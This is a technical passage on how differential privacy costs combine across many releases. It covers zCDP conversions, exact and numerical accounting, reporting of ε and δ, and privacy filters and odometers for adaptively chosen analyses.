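The last step gives a somewhat larger ε′ than necessary because it treats any output with a loss above ε′ as a complete failure. The definition of approximate differential privacy requires δ to cover only the excess, which is small when the loss is just above ε′. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* and Steinke give tighter conversions that partly account for this. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they lower ε′ to about 5.40 and 5.22 respectively. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact total when only the ε and δ of each mechanism are known.

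The ε values do not have to be equal. In general, ρ is half the sum of the ε_j², so

ε′ = ½Σε_j² + √(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε_j²).

Because ρ depends on the square of each ε, a single release at ε = 1 adds as much to ρ as 100 releases at ε = 0.1. If an organisation makes all 101 releases, the total ε is about 8.4, compared with 11 under basic composition.

Adding up ρ is particularly useful for Gaussian noise. For the 100 counts from the first section, each with a Gaussian standard deviation of 42, adding the values of ρ and converting once at the end gives ε′ ≈ 1.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, not far above the exact value of 1. If an analyst instead converts each count to an (ε, 10⁻⁶) guarantee and then applies advanced composition, the result is ε′ ≈ 7.4 with a total δ of about 10⁻⁴. This bound is looser because converting early discards the fact that the losses are normally distributed.

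Gaussian noise also has a lower ρ than Laplace noise of the same variance. A Laplace count at ε = 0.1 has a noise variance of 200, and the conversion from pure privacy gives it ρ = 0.005. Gaussian noise with a variance of 200 has ρ = 0.0025. Over 100 counts, switching to Gaussian noise lowers ε′ from 5.76 to about 3.97.

### When advanced composition helps

The table compares the total ε under the three methods, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for the two forms of advanced composition. Each release satisfies pure differential privacy.

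| Releases (k) | ε per release | Basic composition | 2010 theorem | zCDP route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.31 | 5.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 224 | 103 |

For 10 releases at ε = 0.1, advanced composition gives a worse bound than simply adding the costs. The allowance for bad luck is 5.26 standard deviations, and with so few releases the maximum possible loss of 1 is only about 3 standard deviations above zero. Smith gives k > ln(1/δ), or about 14 releases here, as the rough point at which advanced composition becomes much tighter. Solving the zCDP formula exactly puts the break-even point at

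k = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − ε/2)².

This form of the theorem gives a smaller bound than basic composition only for at least 28 releases when ε is very small, 31 when ε = 0.1 and 111 when ε = 1. For ε of 2 or more, it never gives a smaller bound, because the bound on the mean, ε²/2, is at least as large as ε.

For 100 releases at ε = 1, the bound is 103, slightly worse than the 100 from adding up the ε values. It is the sum of a bound of 50 on the mean total loss and an allowance of 53 for losses above the mean. The 2010 theorem does much worse because its bound on the mean is 172. In practice the choice between 100 and 103 hardly matters, since both are too large to usefully limit an attacker.

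The two rows with totals of 1.71 have the same value of kε², and the zCDP formula depends only on that value. One thousand releases at ε = 0.01 therefore have the same total under this formula as ten releases at ε = 0.1, although basic composition gives the thousand releases a total ten times as large.

The formula contains both √k and k, so the total grows faster than √k. Going from 100 to 1,000 releases at ε = 0.1 multiplies the total by 3.8, while square-root growth alone would multiply it by √10 ≈ 3.2. But Smith observes that keeping the total ε at 1 or below requires a per-release ε below 1/√k, and in that range the square-root term dominates.

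An organisation can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one, since both are valid descriptions of the same release.

### What the organisation gives up

The lower ε requires a positive δ. Under pure differential privacy, no general bound improves on basic composition, as the Laplace example in the previous section showed.

When every release is pure, the new δ is less alarming than the one in the catastrophe mechanism. For the 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the loss exceeds 5.76 with a probability of at most one in a million, and it never exceeds 10. In the survey example, the loss exceeds 5.76 only if an attacker sees at least 79 "yes" answers out of 100, which has a probability of about one in 28 million.

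Making δ smaller also increases ε′ fairly slowly, because ε′ depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). For the same 100 releases, ε′ rises from 5.76 to 6.94 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and to 7.93 at δ = 10⁻¹². The same mechanism satisfies all of these guarantees at once.

If each release has its own δ, these failure probabilities still add up, and the failures may be catastrophic. Smith's proof for this case compares every (ε, δ)-private mechanism with a "leaky" form of randomised response. The leaky version reveals which dataset is the real one with probability δ. Otherwise it behaves like ordinary randomised response and has a loss of ε or −ε. For any fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, post-processing the leaky version's output can reproduce the original mechanism's output, so the original is no less private. Over k releases, the probability of at least one leak is at most kδ. If there is no leak, the total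 loss is a sum of independent ±ε terms, and the tail bound applies with failure probability δ′. The total failure probability is therefore at most kδ + δ′.

The catastrophe mechanism has an infinite privacy loss with probability 1/n, so it does not satisfy ordinary ρ-zCDP for any finite ρ. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* covers such mechanisms with an approximate version, in which the zCDP condition may fail with probability δ. Steinke's theorem for mechanisms with different parameters similarly keeps the sharper formula for ε′ and adds each mechanism's δ_j to the total δ.

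Excluding such failures reduces accuracy on some tasks. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* gives the example of publishing an accurate count for each of D possible categories. Under zCDP, the number of people required grows with √(log D), whereas methods that use the δ of approximate differential privacy can work with a number that does not depend on D.

### How much noise this saves

For the employer's 250 daily counts with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ each, advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the total ε from 25 to about 9.6 and leaves the total δ almost unchanged. The guarantee is still weak, because e^9.6 is about 15,000.

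To decide how much noise to add, the employer can work backwards from a target. Solving the conversion formula for ρ gives

ρ = ( √(ε′ + ln(1/δ)) − √(ln(1/δ)) )²,

which is about 0.0175 for ε′ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Dividing this equally over 250 Laplace releases allows ε ≈ 0.012 per day, three times the 0.004 that basic composition allows. The standard deviation of the noise falls from about 350 to about 120. With Gaussian noise and the exact formula from the first section, it is about 67. Any of these would swamp a count of 12 people in treatment for cancer, but the smaller ones might be acceptable for a city-wide count.

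No method can avoid growth of order √k for every set of k statistics. Steinke presents a lower bound, originally due to Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, for a dataset in which each of n people has k yes-or-no attributes and a mechanism estimates how common each attribute is. If δ ≤ 1/(100n) and k is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, then on some dataset the root-mean-square error of the estimated proportions is at least

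√k / (16n(e^ε − 1)),

or 1/10 if that is smaller. In terms of counts, this is an error of order √k for a fixed ε. The proof shows that accurate estimates of so many attributes must be correlated with the data of the people in the dataset. An attacker can use such a correlation to test whether a particular person took part, and differential privacy limits how strong it can be.

For the flu site's 1,000 running counts, a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 240 if it is Laplace or 134 if it is Gaussian, compared with 1,400 under pure privacy. Each running count differs from the one before by a single entry, so the counts are much more closely related than the attributes in the lower bound. The lower bound therefore does not apply to them, and their error does not have to grow with √T.

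## How exactly can the total privacy cost be computed?

An organisation can compute the total more exactly when it knows more about each release. If it knows only ε and δ for each one, a formula gives the smallest total that holds for every mechanism with those values. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, this lowers the total ε from 5.76 to 4.77 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the organisation also knows what kind of noise each release used, it can often prove a much smaller total.

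### Why randomised response is the worst case

Post-processing a leaky randomised response can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-private mechanism on two neighbouring datasets x and x′. Kairouz and colleagues used this fact to find the exact total privacy cost.

Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give an elementary proof that this simulation is always possible. When δ = 0, the randomised response is the ordinary kind and the proof takes only a few lines. Let P and P′ be the mechanism's output distributions on x and x′, and let the randomised response be "yes" with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) on x and 1/(1 + e^ε) on x′. After a "yes", draw the output from the first of these distributions, and after a "no", from the second:

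T_yes(y) = (e^ε · P(y) − P′(y)) / (e^ε − 1)

T_no(y) = (e^ε · P′(y) − P(y)) / (e^ε − 1)

Both are valid distributions. Each sums to 1, and neither is ever negative because pure differential privacy requires P′(y) ≤ e^ε · P(y) and P(y) ≤ e^ε · P′(y). Averaging them, weighted by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", gives exactly P on x and P′ on x′.

Someone who sees k randomised responses can therefore simulate the outputs of any k mechanisms with the same parameters. By the post-processing theorem, the total privacy loss of those outputs is at most that of the responses. Since randomised response is itself (ε, δ)-private, no smaller bound can hold for all such mechanisms.

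### The formula

It remains to calculate the total for k randomised responses. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the combined release satisfies the following guarantee for every whole number i from 0 to k/2:

ε′ = (k − 2i)ε and δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^k · (1 − δ_i), where

δ_i = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{i−1} C(k, ℓ) · ( e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε) ) / (1 + e^ε)^k.

Here ℓ is the number of "no" answers and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to place them among the k answers. With ℓ "no" answers, the privacy loss is (k − 2ℓ)ε, so it exceeds ε′ only when ℓ is less than i. Each term of the sum is the probability of ℓ "no" answers on x, minus e^(ε′) times the probability of ℓ "no" answers on x′.

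The case k = 2 and δ = 0 is easy to check. For i = 0 the sum is empty, which leaves basic composition, with ε′ = 2ε and δ′ = 0. For i = 1 we get ε′ = 0 and

δ′ = (e^(2ε) − 1) / (1 + e^ε)² = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

A direct calculation confirms this, with p as the probability of a "yes" on x. When ε′ = 0, δ′ is the largest amount by which any event's probability can differ between x and x′. The only result more likely on x than on x′ is two "yes" answers, which has probability p² on x and (1 − p)² on x′. So δ′ = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

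A single randomised response has the same δ′ at ε′ = 0. The second answer doesn't help an attacker who only wants to guess the right dataset as often as possible, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. But when the answers agree, the attacker becomes more confident, which affects δ′ at larger ε′.

### One hundred releases

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the formula gives δ′ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ at ε′ = 4.6 and 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ at ε′ = 4.8. Murtagh and Vadhan state a version that also covers the values of ε′ in between, which gives δ′ = 10⁻⁶ at ε′ ≈ 4.77.

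The loss exceeds 4.77 whenever at least 74 of the 100 answers are "yes", which happens with probability 8.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is more than eight times δ′, because δ′ counts only the excess over the limit. Steinke gives the exact relation for a privacy loss Z:

δ = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) ].

With 74 "yes" answers the loss is 4.8, barely over the limit, so only about 3% of that outcome's probability counts towards δ.

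The table compares the methods on this example, all at δ = 10⁻⁶. The Rényi and Gaussian rows use methods explained below.

| Method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 |
| 2010 theorem | 6.31 |
| zCDP, simple conversion | 5.76 |
| zCDP, Steinke's conversion | 5.22 |
| Rényi differential privacy, Steinke's conversion | 5.07 |
| Gaussian approximation | 4.89 |
| Exact formula | 4.77 |

The exact total is 24% below that of the 2010 theorem. Murtagh and Vadhan report savings of 30–40% in their own comparisons.

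Ordinary counts can reach the same worst case as randomised response. The geometric mechanism adds whole-number noise z with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), a discrete version of Laplace noise. If one person changes a count by 1, every possible output becomes either e^ε times more likely or e^ε times less likely, so the privacy loss is always ε or −ε. Kairouz and colleagues showed that a series of such counts reaches the exact bound.

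### When the releases have different parameters

If every release has the same ε, the total loss depends only on the number of "yes" answers, so 100 releases have 101 possible totals. If the values of ε all differ, each combination of answers can give a different total, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ combinations. Murtagh and Vadhan extended the exact formula to this case, but their version sums over every combination.

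They also proved that computing the exact answer is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P complete"). The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, such as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A #P-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for exact composition would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Almost no one expects such a method to exist. The result holds even if every δ is zero and the ε values add up to less than a small constant.

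In practice this hardly matters, because the organisation can approximate the exact ε as closely as it likes. Murtagh and Vadhan's algorithm takes an error tolerance η and returns an ε that is never below the exact value. The returned ε is also at most η above the exact value for a slightly smaller δ, e^(−η/2) · δ. When the average ε per release is fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as k³/η. For 100 releases averaging ε = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is on the order of 10⁸ steps, which a laptop can run quickly. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

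### Why ε and δ are not enough

The exact formula must cover every mechanism with the given ε and δ, including ones much worse than the one the organisation used. In the previous section's example of converting 100 Gaussian counts to (ε, δ) too early, the exact formula only lowers the total ε from 7.4 to about 4.0, while the true total is about 1.

zCDP avoids early conversion by keeping a single number, ρ, for each release. The alternatives below keep more information or convert it more accurately.

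**Rényi differential privacy** bounds the average of an exponential of the privacy loss at a chosen order α > 1. A mechanism satisfies it with bound r(α) if, for all neighbouring datasets,

E[ e^((α−1)Z) ] ≤ e^((α−1)·r(α)).

Its composition rule is that the bounds add at each order: r(α) = r₁(α) + … + r_k(α).

zCDP is the special case in which r(α) is at most ρα for every α. Keeping the whole curve lowers the total in the running example from 5.22 to 5.07. The remaining gap to 4.77 comes from the final conversion, since bounds on averages do not determine the exact probability of large losses.

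A **trade-off function** f describes how well an attacker can tell x from x′. For each false-alarm rate a, f(a) is the lowest missed-detection rate that any test can achieve. The function contains the same information as the full list of (ε, δ) pairs that the mechanism satisfies.

In f-differential privacy, mechanisms with trade-off functions f₁, …, f_k compose to f = f₁ ⊗ … ⊗ f_k, where ⊗ gives the trade-off function for a test based on all the outputs together.

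This product is usually hard to calculate by hand, but **Gaussian differential privacy** has a simple rule. A mechanism is μ-GDP if telling x from x′ is at least as hard as telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The Gaussian mechanism has μ = Δ₂/σ.

Its composition rule is μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

The formula in the first section then converts μ to ε and δ exactly. In the previous section, 100 Gaussian counts with noise variance 200 had a total ε of 3.97 under the zCDP conversion. Their exact total is μ ≈ 0.71, or ε ≈ 3.31 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

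Exact accounting also shows that Laplace noise can need more variance than Gaussian noise for the same privacy guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues argued that there is nothing special about Gaussian noise under composition, because their sufficient condition requires the same variance from Laplace noise. They are right about the growth rate, but the constants differ. For the employer's 250 daily counts with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the exact formula lowers the standard deviation of Laplace noise from about 120 to about 94. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of only 67, which is about half the variance.

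### The Gaussian approximation

GDP is also a useful approximation for other kinds of noise. In the running example, the total loss has a mean of about 0.5 and a variance of about 1, the same as for a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1. The exact conversion for μ = 1 gives ε ≈ 4.89 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The earlier normal estimate of 5.25 was higher because it counted every loss above the limit in full.

Here the approximation is slightly above the exact value of 4.77, so using it would be safe, but it is not a proven upper bound in general. Randomised response at ε = 0.1 does not satisfy GDP with μ = 0.1, because the smallest valid μ is about 0.125. Composing 100 such responses gives μ ≈ 1.25 and ε ≈ 6.3, which is worse than the zCDP bound.

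For subsampled mechanisms the approximation can be far too low. These use a random part of the data in each release, which usually improves privacy because any one person is often left out. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 releases, each including any given person with probability 0.001, and each time publishes the number of sampled people who are ill, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual central-limit formula gives

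μ ≈ 0.001 · √1000 · √(e⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.23,

which converts to ε ≈ 0.98 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

A simple attack shows that this is wrong. Suppose that at most one person in the dataset is ill, and the attacker checks whether any of the 1,000 figures exceeds 2.5. The probability of this is 0.00029 if no one is ill and 0.0016 if one person is, because a figure that includes the ill person is much more likely to exceed 2.5. At ε = 0.98, δ must therefore be at least 0.0016 − e^0.98 · 0.00029 ≈ 0.0009, which is hundreds of times the δ that the approximation gives.

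The approximation fails because the privacy loss is tiny in almost every release and occasionally large. On average, the sample includes the person in only one of the 1,000 releases, so the total can depend on a single rare event. The normal curve fits the middle of the total's distribution much better than its tail.

### Adding up the full distribution

The most direct method is to numerically calculate the distribution of the total privacy loss, which is the sum Z = Z₁ + … + Z_k from the previous section. Steinke proves that for independent releases with fixed output distributions on x and x′, the distribution of Z is the convolution of the individual privacy-loss distributions.

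A program that does this is called a numerical accountant. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the range of possible losses into a fine grid and round each loss up to the next grid point.
2. Apply a fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into ordinary multiplication.
3. Multiply the transforms of the k releases, or raise one transform to the power k if the releases are identical, and transform back.
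4. Use Steinke's formula for δ to find the total δ for any chosen ε.

Rounding each loss up to the grid can only overstate the total, by at most k times the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.0001, this adds at most 0.01 to the total ε of 100 releases. The transform, however, treats the range of losses as a circle, so a total beyond the top end reappears at the bottom as a small or negative loss. To avoid understating the loss, the program needs a wide enough range and must add the probability of anything outside it to δ. Ordinary computer arithmetic also has errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, which can exceed a very small δ. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data (2026)* found privacy-loss distributions less numerically stable than the curve of δ against ε in one calculation involving subsampling.

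Numerical accountants are often called lossless because their description of the loss converts exactly to ε and δ. But they still need a pair of output distributions that covers the worst case over all neighbouring datasets. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, studied this problem for DP-SGD, a common private training method that adds Gaussian noise to updates computed from random batches of records. When batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, one pair is worst for one range of likelihood ratios and another pair is worst for the rest, so a lossless accountant must combine the two. A Rényi accountant needs a pair that is worst only at the order α it uses, which can be less pessimistic. Bok found that his Rényi bound gave a smaller total for various training settings, though not all.

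### Accounting errors

A privacy accountant can also give the wrong total if its formula assumes a different mechanism from the one in use. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) gives an example from systems that generate synthetic records in many small steps, using private data in each step. Such a system might draw a new random subset of people for every step, or draw one subset and use it for the whole output. With 100 steps and subsets containing 1% of the people, the first method uses a given person's record about once on average. The second has a 1% chance of using the record in all 100 steps and otherwise never uses it. The average is the same, but the formula for fresh subsets does not apply to the second method.

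A similar problem arises when each record goes into exactly one of t batches, but the accountant assumes that it joins each batch independently with probability 1/t. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) compares ways of handling this. If δ_ind(ε) is the curve for independent sampling, one valid upper bound for the removal of a record is

δ(ε) ≤ δ_ind( ln(1 + λ(e^ε − 1)) ) / λ, with λ = 1 − (1 − 1/t)^t.

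For 1,000 batches, λ is about 0.63, so the bound on δ at ε = 1 is 1.6 times the δ for independent sampling at ε = 0.74. That δ is already larger than the δ for independent sampling at ε = 1.

Some privacy accounting methods estimate the loss by simulation when exact calculation is too hard. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) points out that the guarantees from simulation hold only with high probability, or require the mechanism to sometimes refuse to answer. It gives deterministic calculations, one based on Rényi differential privacy and another that works better when the privacy requirement is strict.

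### What to report

The same release can have different values of ε, all correctly calculated, depending on the choice of δ. A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has ε ≈ 4.89 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that an organisation can choose δ to make its ε look smaller. The published values for the 2020 US Census redistricting data were ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so comparing that ε with one calculated at δ = 10⁻⁵ would be misleading.

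NIST published its final advice on such claims in March 2025, as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), NIST asks organisations in these guidelines to report the original parameters, such as ρ or μ, because converting them loses precision. Near and Darais (2023) gave the same advice in the draft and explained that reporting the original parameters lets others repeat the conversion with a different δ. In the draft's example, a mechanism with ρ = 0.1 has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

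A single (ε, δ) pair also leaves out most of the information about what a test could detect. Taken alone, ε = 4.89 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would allow a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect up to 99% of true cases. If the mechanism has μ = 1, such a test can detect at most 26%. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommends publishing μ, which it considers the most accurate short summary for the training method that Bok studied, though it accepts that μ is less accurate for Laplace noise. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* adds that μ isn't on the same scale as the ε values readers are used to. Publishing the whole trade-off curve would avoid this loss of accuracy, but curves are harder to compare than single numbers.

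## What if each analysis is chosen after seeing earlier results?

Analysts usually look at one result before deciding what to ask next. The effect on privacy accounting depends on how much they decide along the way, as these examples show:

- An analyst plans 100 counts with ε = 0.1 each. If the first count shows that many employees are in treatment for cancer, the next ones look at individual offices. Otherwise they look at other illnesses. The questions depend on earlier answers, but the number of counts and their ε values do not.
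- An analyst makes a rough count at ε = 0.1 and repeats it at ε = 1 if the result looks interesting. The privacy parameters now depend on earlier answers too, which researchers call fully adaptive composition.
- An employer and a health insurer each run a query system with data on the same people. An analyst asks one system a question, uses the answer to choose a question for the other, and then goes back to the first. The name for this is concurrent composition.

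### When the parameters are fixed in advance

Rogers, Roth and colleagues describe adaptive composition as a game in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). In each round, an adversary chooses two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism that satisfies the privacy parameters fixed for that round, then sees the mechanism's output. A hidden bit, the same in every round, determines whether the mechanism runs on the first dataset or the second, and the adversary tries to guess the bit.

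Basic composition still holds in this game. Suppose the j-th mechanism is ε_j-private whatever the earlier outputs were. The probability of a list of outputs is a product of conditional probabilities:

Pr[M(x) = (y₁, …, y_k)] = ∏_j Pr[M_j(x; y₁, …, y_{j−1}) = y_j].

Each term in the product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_j) between x and x′, so the product changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k). The earlier proof needed independence only to write the joint probability as a product.

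For advanced composition, the losses Z₁, …, Z_k may now depend on one another, but given the outputs so far, each loss still lies between −ε and ε and has a mean of at most ε²/2. If we subtract from each loss its mean given the past, the running totals of the differences form a martingale, which means the next difference has mean zero whatever happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same tail bound for martingales as for sums of independent terms. The 100 adaptive counts therefore have the same total, ε = 5.76 at δ = 10⁻⁶, as 100 counts chosen in advance.

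The exact total of 4.77 also holds when each analysis depends on earlier results. We can draw all 100 randomised responses before the analyst starts. Whatever the analyst asks in round j, post-processing the j-th response can reproduce the answer. This argument requires knowing every ε_j at the start, because otherwise we don't know which responses to draw.

### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues give an example in which even the number of releases is not known in advance. An analyst asks one query after another, each with Laplace noise and the same ε, until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. This could go on for a very long time, so the procedure has no useful fixed privacy guarantee. If it stops after k rounds, can the analyst then apply a composition theorem for k releases?

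Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this case. A privacy filter starts with a budget (ε, δ), checks the parameters of each release before it happens, and stops the sequence if the release would exceed the budget. The whole interaction must be (ε, δ)-differentially private however the analyst behaves. A privacy odometer has no budget and instead reports an upper bound on the privacy loss after every release. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds must hold at once.

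Adding up the ε values works for both. PINQ, the query system described earlier, is in effect a filter of this kind.

The advanced composition formula does not work as an odometer because it limits the loss only after a number of releases fixed in advance. An adversary can keep asking for randomised responses and stop as soon as the total loss is unusually high. This is unlikely at any one step, but the chance that it happens at some point grows with the number of steps. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer for a dataset of n people must, up to constant factors, replace ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(ln(n)/δ). For n = 1,000, this raises the square-root term by only about 7% at δ = 10⁻⁶, but by about 28% at δ = 0.05.

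In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues built tighter odometers from martingale inequalities that hold at all times simultaneously. Their bounds stay close to the advanced composition curve, even though that curve is valid only at a fixed time.

### Filters that add up one number

A filter only has to protect one budget, which makes its task easier. The simplest filters add up a single parameter and allow the next release only if the sum stays within the budget:

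| Definition of privacy | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|
| Pure differential privacy | ε₁ + … + ε_t ≤ ε |
| zCDP | ρ₁ + … + ρ_t ≤ ρ |
| Rényi differential privacy at a fixed order α | r₁(α) + … + r_t(α) ≤ r |
| Gaussian differential privacy | μ₁² + … + μ_t² ≤ μ² |

In each case the whole interaction satisfies the guarantee on the right-hand side, just as it would if the analyst had fixed the parameters in advance. Feldman and Zrnic (2020) proved this for Rényi differential privacy in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*.

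The proof for zCDP is short. Let Z be the total privacy loss so far and R the sum of the ρ values so far, and for any t > 0 follow the quantity

e^(tZ − t(t+1)R).

This quantity starts at 1. The ρ of the next release is set before its output is seen, so by the definition of zCDP the release cannot raise the average. The average is therefore at most 1 when the sequence stops. Since R is at most ρ at that point, E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ), and the whole interaction satisfies ρ-zCDP.

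With a budget of ρ = 0.5, for example, an analyst could make 50 releases at ε = 0.1, which together use ρ = 0.25. If the results look promising, the analyst could then make one release at ε = 0.7, which uses 0.245, and still have enough left for another at ε = 0.1.

The next table shows the total ε each filter needs to allow the 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each, with δ = 10⁻⁶ where the method uses δ.

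| Method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Exact formula, parameters fixed in advance | 4.77 |
| Rényi filter, best order chosen in advance | 5.07 |
| zCDP filter, Steinke's conversion | 5.22 |
| zCDP filter, simple conversion | 5.76 |
| Gaussian filter | 6.3 |
| Advanced filter of Rogers and colleagues | 8.66 |
| Pure filter | 10 |

The 2016 filter has the right growth rate but large constants. Whitehouse and colleagues removed most of the excess in the constants by extending the Rényi and zCDP filters to releases that each have their own δ. Some later papers describe the result as essentially matching advanced composition, while others describe it as having worse constants than non-adaptive accounting. Both descriptions are correct, because advanced composition itself gives a larger total than the exact formula.

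Feldman and Zrnic also used their filter to give each person a separate budget. Suppose every round publishes a total with Gaussian noise, and a person may contribute anything from 0 to 1. Someone who contributes 0.1 has a ρ one hundredth of the maximum. Contributions depend on the question, and therefore on earlier outputs, so this accounting needs a filter even when the noise level never changes. Once a person's budget runs out, later rounds leave out that person's record and continue with the others. *S-BDT* (2023) uses this method to train decision trees.

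### Why exact accounting can fail

Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) proved in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that the "natural filter" based on exact accounting is not valid in general. After each release, this filter composes the trade-off functions used so far, which describe how well an attacker can tell x from x′, and stops before the result falls below the budget curve.

As a small example of the problem, suppose the budget is e^ε = 2 and δ = 1/3, which is far too large for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. The first release is a randomised response that returns "yes" with probability 2/3 on x and 1/3 on x′. The second release is either a leak, which reveals the real dataset with probability 1/3 and otherwise reveals nothing, or another randomised response, which returns "yes" with probability 3/4 on x and 1/4 on x′.

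The table shows how much each combination adds to δ, which is the amount by which its probability on x exceeds twice its probability on x′.

| First answer | Followed by the leak | Followed by the second response |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| "No" | 1/9 | 0 |
| Total δ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both options meet the budget if the analyst commits to one in advance, so the natural filter allows either. But an analyst who asks for the second response after a "yes" and the leak after a "no" gets the larger entry in each row, so the true δ is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. The filter misses this because it checks only the path the analyst took.

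Tran and colleagues found the same failure with subsampled Gaussian mechanisms. In their counterexample, x contains one record and x′ is empty. Each of three releases includes the record with probability 1/2 and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Including the record shifts the mean of the first release from 0 to 1.3. If the first output is at most 0.65, the shifts in the next two releases are 0.1 and 10; otherwise both are 2.

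A shift of 10 is unmistakable, so when the record is present, the first continuation proves it about half the time. Two shifts of 2 give weaker evidence more often. The trade-off curves of the two continuations cross, so neither is more private at every false-alarm rate.

A low first output suggests that the record is absent. Only strong evidence would then change the attacker's mind, so the continuation with the shift of 10 is more useful. After a high first output, the two medium shifts are more useful. The adaptive rule gives the attacker the better continuation in both cases.

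Tran and colleagues set the budget to the tightest curve that allows both continuations. The natural filter lets every release through, but their calculations show that the combined output breaks the budget around the point where the curves cross. This also happens when the budget covers both adding and removing a record.

### When the natural filter is valid

Tran and colleagues proved that the natural filter is valid if, for any two sequences of mechanisms that could follow a release, one is at least as private as the other at every false-alarm rate. An attacker then gains nothing by switching between the sequences. Gaussian mechanisms meet this condition because composing them gives another Gaussian trade-off function, and a larger μ is always less private.

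They also proved a near-converse. The filter fails for some budget if two continuations cross with different slopes and at least one available mechanism has a trade-off curve whose slope changes smoothly over some interval. The result covers Laplace noise and subsampled Gaussian noise, but not discrete noise in general.

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, independently found that the natural filter can fail. Their version of the converse also covers discrete outputs, including the rounded losses that numerical accountants use. The condition is strict even for randomised responses. A single response is always less private than another with a smaller ε, so the natural filter is valid for two rounds. But the curve for two responses can cross the curve for one response with a larger ε, and with three or more rounds the filter fails for some budgets.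 Choosing an (ε, δ) pair or a Gaussian curve as the budget does not prevent this failure for general mechanisms.

Regehr and colleagues also limit how badly the filter can fail. With an (ε, δ) budget and at most k releases, each equally hard to distinguish in both directions, the interaction is still (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differentially private, where χ is of order

(log k + log(1 + 1/ε)) · log(1/δ).

For k = 100 releases at δ = 10⁻⁶, log k · log(1/δ) is about 64, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The theorem rules out a complete loss of privacy, but its bound is too loose for an organisation to report. It is not known whether the dependence on k is necessary.

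### Valid filters that waste less of the budget

Regehr and colleagues give a general method for building valid filters. After each release, the filter replaces the remaining budget with a smaller one, chosen so that the release and the new budget together stay within the old budget. They call filters built this way residue filters, and all the single-number filters above are examples.

With a Gaussian budget, the recipe leads to a better filter. For a release at ε = 0.1, the ordinary Gaussian filter subtracts about 0.0157 from the budget's μ², because the smallest valid μ for that release is about 0.125. The new filter instead finds the largest Gaussian budget it can keep, and subtracts only about 0.0100 while the remaining budget is large. In the limit of small releases and a large budget, it allows on average π/2 times as many pure releases (about 57% more), as many as exact accounting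 would allow if the analyses were fixed in advance.

For subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, Tran and colleagues propose an approximate filter based on a central limit theorem for adaptive losses. When the sampling rate q is small, it adds up

½q²(e^(μ²/σ²) − 1)

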